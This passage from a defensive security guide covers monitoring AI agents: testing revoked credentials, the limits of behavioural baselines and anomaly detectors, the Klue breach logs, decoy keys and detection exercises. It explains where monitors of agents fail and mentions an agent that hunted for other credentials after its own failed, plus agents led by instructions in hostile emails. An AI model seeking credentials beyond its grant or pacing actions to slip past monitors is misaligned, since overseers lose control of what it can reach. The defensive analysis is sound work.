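After an agent is retired, somebody should try every credential in its inventory entry with one harmless request, such as reading a test record, and note when each credential last worked. The tester should also send a harmless message to the agent's old web address. Making the same requests before the retirement confirms that they work, so a later refusal is evidence that access has ended.

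The tester also needs to look at the reason for a refusal. A timeout may mean that the service was down, and a refusal based on the network address doesn't show that the key would fail from another address. Some services let an application check directly whether an OAuth token is still active. HubSpot's 2026 interface does this for both access tokens and refresh tokens. The tester should check both, because a refused access token may have expired while the refresh token still works.

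Suppose the analyst left at 17:00 on Friday, and the tests gave these results:

| Credential | Last worked | Time since departure |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | Friday, 17:50 | 50 minutes |
| GitHub token | Monday, 10:00 | 2 days 17 hours |
| HubSpot refresh token | Tuesday, 11:00 | 3 days 18 hours |
| Shared AWS key | Thursday, 15:00 | 5 days 22 hours |

The company's result is 5 days and 22 hours, even though it disabled her account on time. An average of the four would hide the AWS key, which a thief could have used throughout. If the company tests once a day, a credential could keep working for up to a day after its last successful test, so the tester should also check the service's log for later successful use.

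The test covers only the credentials in the inventory. The tester can look for others by searching each service's logs for activity under the agent's or the analyst's name after the last credential stopped working, and by checking again for keys that either of them created. The tester should repeat the requests a week later in case a script or an administrator has restored access. After that, the tester should destroy the copies of the old secrets kept for the test.

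## Monitoring agents, and why anomaly detection struggles

After revoking credentials, a company still has to monitor the agents it keeps and any credentials its inventory missed. Security teams already look for unusual behaviour in employees' accounts and service accounts, and may plan to do the same for agents. This works well for a program that repeats one job, but much less well for an agent whose job changes with every request.

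### How a behavioural baseline works

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes two ways of detecting intrusions. Signature detection looks for patterns that somebody has already identified as harmful. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect, so it can in principle notice an attack that nobody has seen before. It usually works in three steps:

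1. The detector learns what each identity normally does, such as which systems it contacts, at what hours, and how much data it reads. This record is the behavioural baseline.
2. It scores new activity against the baseline. The score is high if the identity has never done such a thing before, or if an amount is far from its average.
3. It sends the highest scores to an analyst, who decides whether each one is an attack.

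Some detectors add more points of comparison. The one in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) keeps baselines for roles, devices and contexts as well as individual users, and compares users with their peers.

A nightly backup account suits this method. Suppose it copies about 1,000,000 records at 02:00 every night, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20,000. If a thief uses the account to copy another 100,000 records, that night's total is five standard deviations above the average, and an analyst should look at it.

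An employee's general-purpose agent might read 50 records one day and 10,000 the next, with an average of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000. If a thief copies 7,000 records on top of an average day's work, the total is 10,000, which is only 1.75 standard deviations above the average and the same as one of the employee's own busy days.

Even a backup account needs a carefully chosen baseline. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company whose backup traffic at night was about 30 times its daytime level. Baselines that ignored the hour raised false alarms on the backups. They also caught only 2 of 14 suspicious spikes in copying between sites, because the nightly peaks made large transfers look ordinary. Separate baselines for each hour caught 7 of the 14 and raised no false alarms.

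### Why an agent has no steady normal

An agent's behaviour depends on what people ask it to do. A detector whose baseline comes from a month of bug fixes will flag the agent's first query of the sales database, even if the user wanted that query. If the detector then learns to accept such queries, it will also accept them from someone who has stolen the agent's credentials. After a few months of varied work, the baseline may cover so much that the detector flags hardly anything.

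The same request can also lead an agent to take different steps. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic agent that advises a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent can correctly look up orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. Four independent lookups can come in 24 orders, so a detector that memorises sequences needs a great many examples. Canale tested a detector that flags unlikely sequences of events. It found 81% of the attacks on people's accounts but raised about 14,000 false alarms a day.

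Speed is a poor signal too. An agent summarising a quarter's complaints may open 500 records in ten minutes every week, which would look like theft if a person did it. Slow work doesn't prove that a person is responsible either. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists how to recognise AI systems acting outside human control, and all three doubted that timing would be reliable. One said that an agent with no deadline might divide a large task into ordinary steps at an ordinary pace without intending to deceive anyone.

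A baseline also goes out of date when somebody changes the agent. A new model may choose different tools for the same request, and a new tool adds calls that the detector has never seen. If a company moves all its agents to a new model on one day, the resulting alarms arrive together. Canale simulated a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, but not model updates. The simulated events raised the baselines' false alarms from 317 to 393 a day. Restarting the baseline after each update avoids some of these alarms but leaves the agent without a useful baseline while the detector relearns.

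Shared identities also make anomalies harder to detect. When an agent works under an employee's identity, the baseline combines their activity, so behaviour that would be unusual for either alone may appear normal. When a local agent uses three or more identities, each baseline covers only part of its work. Analysts can't reliably separate the employee's activity from the agent's afterwards, as Canale and Soulis concluded that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary software on a developer's workstation. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it futile to try, and recommended monitoring agents as if they were people. That may be enough to notice harm, but not to establish whether the employee or the agent caused it.

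Anomaly detectors struggle with dormant agents because there is no recent behaviour to learn from. Nearly two-thirds of the connected chatbots in Token Security's data had never run, so anything they did would be new. Comparing them with similar agents can partly make up for the missing history. But if a detector waits to collect more history before raising alarms, someone using stolen credentials may finish before it raises one.

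Misuse is hardest to detect when every action is permitted. If a support agent is allowed to read customer records, the database receives the same valid request whether the agent is acting for a legitimate user, for someone who stole its token, or on instructions in a hostile email.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a detector had none of these problems and was right 95% of the time about misuse and 99% of the time about legitimate work. It would still be nearly useless in a company where misuse is rare. Axelsson showed why with Bayes' theorem, which here takes this form:

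P(misuse | alarm) = P(misuse) × P(alarm | misuse) ÷ P(alarm)

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which one in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The detector raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, analysts spend about 17 hours a day to find one malicious session about every ten and a half days.

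Better detection hardly helps, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. The table compares some changes to the detector with a much simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever anyone uses a credential that has been idle for 180 days. The figures are based on the assumptions that one such credential is used legitimately each day and that a tenth of malicious sessions use one.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Malicious sessions found in 100 days, of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
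|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector: 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Same detector with 100% detection | 100 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same detector with 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 1 | 9.5 | 1 in 12 |
| Any use of a credential idle for 180 days | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The dormancy rule catches far less misuse than the detector is supposed to, and most of its alarms are still false. But it raises only one alarm a day, so somebody can check it properly, usually by asking the credential's owner, whereas an analyst who gets 100 will probably start skipping them. The only baseline the rule needs is the date a credential was last used. A detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would be better than either, but it's unclear whether anyone could build one for agents.

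Axelsson's example had two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors in the studies available in 2000 had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than that. There were no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but research on operators of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm long before half its warnings were false.

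### Agents with one narrow job

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about agents. It argues that they are in some respects more predictable than people because they follow programmed objectives and constraints, so their behaviour can be defined more precisely. The paper offers no measurements and concedes that agents may also be better at evading detection. Still, the argument is plausible for an agent with one narrow job, such as issuing refunds, because its activity doesn't change with holidays, new roles or curiosity about other data, as an employee's might.

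TraceAegis, a system that Liu and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the best support for this view. It needs only the log of an agent's tool calls, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. The researchers built one agent that matches patients' symptoms to clinic departments and another that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer, then collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from each. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent made a sequence of calls that never occurred in normal work. In the rest, the sequence was familiar but its content made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

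TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which normal runs use them. Tools on the same level can come in any order, so the system accepts orthopaedics before psychiatry or the reverse. It then splits each run into short chains, such as "read the symptoms, recommend a department, fetch its checklist". A language model writes a rule for each kind of chain, for example which symptoms lead to orthopaedics. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unknown chain or breaks a rule.

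With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs and 93% of the purchasing agent's. Without TraceAegis, the same model caught about 78% and 76%. Most of the gain for the clinic agent came from splitting runs into chains. Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent in use at a technology company to search software for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that an internal test team had planted.

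The test conditions favoured the detector in several ways. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that gets a different request every few minutes. Liu and colleagues also designed both the normal tasks and the anomalies for the two main tests, and real users would probably be more varied. TraceAegis also never discards a relationship it has learned, which is reasonable for a stable agent, but if the job keeps changing, the list of acceptable chains can only grow.

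The false-alarm rate is the larger concern. The published scores are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs that wrongly flagged 10 of the normal clinic runs (3.3%) and 21 of the normal purchasing runs (7%). If one run in 100,000 were malicious, as in the earlier example, only about one clinic alarm in 3,500 would be real. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day would produce three to seven false alarms daily, which a company might accept for one agent that moves money but couldn't accept for several hundred agents. Newer language models may lower these rates, since the weakest model in the test did much worse than the best.

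### Baselines for services in a simulated company

Canale's November 2026 study simulated a whole company instead of one agent. Its 200 people and 23 services produced about 415,000 log events a day, to which Canale added 26 types of attack. Behavioural baselines detected 57% of the attacks on people's accounts and 38% of those on non-human identities, which in this study were services, jobs, machines and their credentials, but also raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they detected 7% of all attacks.

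Three of the eight attack types behind the 38% figure were large data transfers, each visible in only one log, and the detector had no baselines for those logs. The figure therefore doesn't show that software is less predictable than people. If the eight types were about equally common, the baselines found roughly 60% of attacks of the other five types, much the same as for people. After Canale added hourly baselines for the logs that lacked them, the recommended detection system caught 29 of 39 such transfers, up from none.

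Combining signals helped far more than any single baseline. The strongest system kept a risk score for each identity, gave less weight to rules that fired often, and passed some of the risk to linked identities, such as a person and her laptop. It found 71% of the attacks while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. But it depended heavily on rules that Canale had tuned to known attacks. It found 97% of the attack types available during tuning and 30% of those written afterwards.

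Detecting attacks would be harder in a real company. In the simulation, every system kept complete logs, and shared identifiers linked them. There were also about 35 attacks a day, so about one in ten baseline alarms concerned an attack. With one attack every ten days and the same number of false alarms, only about one alarm in 3,300 would concern an attack. The simulated services also didn't include any AI agents. A narrow production agent might behave much like one of these services, but a general-purpose assistant wouldn't.

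Canale also ran the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include activity by a team posing as attackers. The baselines found 37% of that activity with 32,000 false alarms a day, and none when limited to 100 false alarms a day. These records come from a single source and lack the links between systems that the best detector relied on, so they are a harder test than most companies' records would be, but they are the only real company logs in the study.

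A company with too many alarms may want a language model to sort them. In one of Canale's tests, models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but also every alarm for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Results were much better when fixed rules sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts and the model could dismiss only the rest. With Google's Gemini 4 in this role, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model lost none of 127 detected attacks in three simulations and four of 128 in three more. Attackers who adapt to such a model can get more of their alarms dismissed, which is another reason to limit what it can dismiss.

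Experience in the industry fits these results. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that, after years of trying to flag unusual server and browser behaviour, "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better. But in Canale's simulation, 29 general signatures raised 4,640 false alarms a day while finding 73% of the attacks. Rules with more context, and with exceptions for each identity's ordinary work, found 52% with no more than ten false alarms a day.

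### What the Klue logs showed

The attackers in the Klue breach used valid tokens but still left clear traces in customers' Salesforce logs, which Datadog lists. Klue's integration had a fixed job, so the change in its behaviour was easy to see. The last column gives an assessment of whether the same signal would stand out for an agent.

| Signal | What the logs contained | Would it stand out for an agent? |
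|---|---|---|
| Burst of reading | Automated queries across contacts, contracts, support cases and other types of record | Yes for a narrow agent, but not for one that writes broad reports |
| Failed requests | Attempts to read tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read | Less clearly, because agents often try a call and then correct it |
| Network address | Requests from addresses that Klue later attributed to the attackers | Yes if the agent runs on a fixed server, less so on a laptop |
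| Client software | Requests labelled as coming from a general-purpose Python library | Yes, unless the agent writes and runs its own scripts |
| Login by refresh token | Renewed access at some of the affected customers | No, because ordinary renewal looks the same |

Whether a customer could see these signals depended on which logs it kept. One type of Salesforce log entry includes the caller's address but not the client software, while another includes both. A customer with only the first type could not have searched for the Python scripts.

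Datadog published its list eleven days after the theft began, so the list shows what could have been detected but not whether anyone detected it in time. Detection also has to be fast. Foulger describes a theft using tokens from Salesloft Drift in which the attacker logged in from a rare address, ran queries, started a bulk export and submitted a request to delete a job, all within one minute. A product from Darktrace, the security vendor Foulger works for, was running at the affected customer and suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's confirmation.

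In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, but 2 of the 16 automatic actions a day affected legitimate work. People who reviewed every alarm contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. A company should probably reserve automatic suspension for signals that legitimate activity almost never triggers and for credentials it can quickly restore.

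### Signals that don't need a baseline

The more useful signals for agents depend on a rule that somebody can state beforehand, so they don't require the agent to be predictable. They do require good logs. Besides the separate entries for agent, user and credential that any audit record should have, an analyst looking for misuse needs:

- the number of records or bytes in each call, as well as the operation
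- the caller's network address and client software, and the destination of any data sent out
- failed requests and the reasons they failed
- the task as the user assigned it, linked to every call the agent made for it
- the versions of the model and tools, so that the analyst can tell an update from an attack

The assigned task may contain personal or confidential information, so fewer people should have access to that part of the log.

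Fixed limits on volume and destination are the simplest rules to enforce. Suppose a sales integration normally reads 5,000 records a day and the company caps it at 50,000. At the top speed of the Klue scripts, a thief would reach the cap in about 25 seconds. A list of permitted destinations prevents an agent from sending customer data to an unknown address, even if it reads an email with instructions to do so. The main risk is that the cap blocks a legitimate job, such as an annual export, so the owner needs a quick way to raise it for a day.

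An alert on a dormant credential has to trigger at the moment of use, because that use resets the credential's last-used date. The alert should show the owner's name and any schedule in the inventory, so an analyst can dismiss an annual job in a minute or two. If nobody can explain the use, the analyst should suspend the credential before investigating. The alert doesn't help when a busy program shares the key. It is also a poor substitute for revoking credentials that nobody needs.

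A decoy credential is a key that no program has any reason to use. The security team puts it where an intruder might look, such as a configuration file or an old support case, gives it no permissions, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Since the key has almost no legitimate use, most alarms deserve attention. False alarms come mainly from security scanners and curious employees.

Decoy credentials suit agents particularly well, because an agent whose own credential fails may look for another, as the PocketOS agent did. A decoy would reveal this behavior without letting the agent do any damage. The thieves who used Drift's tokens searched the stolen Salesforce data for keys to other systems, so a decoy there might have exposed them, though only after they had copied the data. A decoy can't reveal a thief who already has the right token and doesn't look for more.

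Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task comes closest to detecting misuse of permitted actions. Bollinger and colleagues suggest asking whether authorised actions are proportionate and appropriate for the task. Their three specialists considered an agent's output the most reliable sign of trouble, especially when the agent does far more than the task requires. An agent asked to correct one address shouldn't read 4,000 customer records, even if it has often read that many before. The specialists were giving opinions about rogue AI systems, and nobody has tested the idea on a company's agents.

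For repetitive work, the comparison can be a fixed rule, such as "an address correction reads at most five records and changes one". For varied work, a language model has to judge whether the agent's actions are proportionate to the task. At 10,000 sessions a day, even a 1% error rate would bring back the hundred false alarms. A company could limit the model's review to tasks that delete data, move money or send something outside. If those made up 2% of sessions, the same error rate would produce two false alarms a day. The comparison also fails if hostile text supplied the task, or if a thief uses the token directly, without a task. In the second case, an analyst who compares the agent's log with the database's can see activity that has no matching task, which is a warning sign.

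### Testing detection with harmless misuse

A company sees too few real attacks to measure its detection rate from them, and *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* mentions the scarcity of labelled attacks as a recurring obstacle. The company can instead have a tester imitate misuse with invented records and test credentials, without telling the analysts when the test will happen.

| Exercise | What should detect it |
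|---|---|
| Use a test credential that has been idle for more than 180 days | The dormancy alert |
| Try a decoy key found in a configuration file | The decoy alert |
| Read 60,000 invented records through an agent with a cap of 50,000 | The volume limit |
| Use a test agent's token from an unfamiliar address | The address rule |
| Assign one address correction, then read 500 invented records under the same task | The comparison with the task |

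Somebody who didn't write the detection rules should design about half of the exercises, because Canale's tuned system did badly on attacks that weren't considered during tuning. If the analysts detect all of 20 varied exercises, the company can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of similar misuse. One exercise a year is too few to support an estimate like this.

For each exercise, the tester should record the time from the first action to the moment an analyst recognises the activity as misuse. The time of the software's alarm is a poor substitute, because the alarm may sit in a queue overnight. If nobody notices an exercise, the tester should count it as a failure rather than leave it out of the average.

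The company should also count the alarms each analyst receives per day in the same weeks, including false alarms. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each alarm can handle about 20 a day, with little time for anything else. If there are 60, detection will become slower than the measured times, because people soon stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. A new rule is worth adding only if it detects exercises that the other rules miss and keeps the total number of alarms within what the analysts can read.

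How quickly analysts need to detect a problem depends on how much damage the agent can do first, so they can take longer over an agent with a low cap on how much data it can read than over one with no cap.
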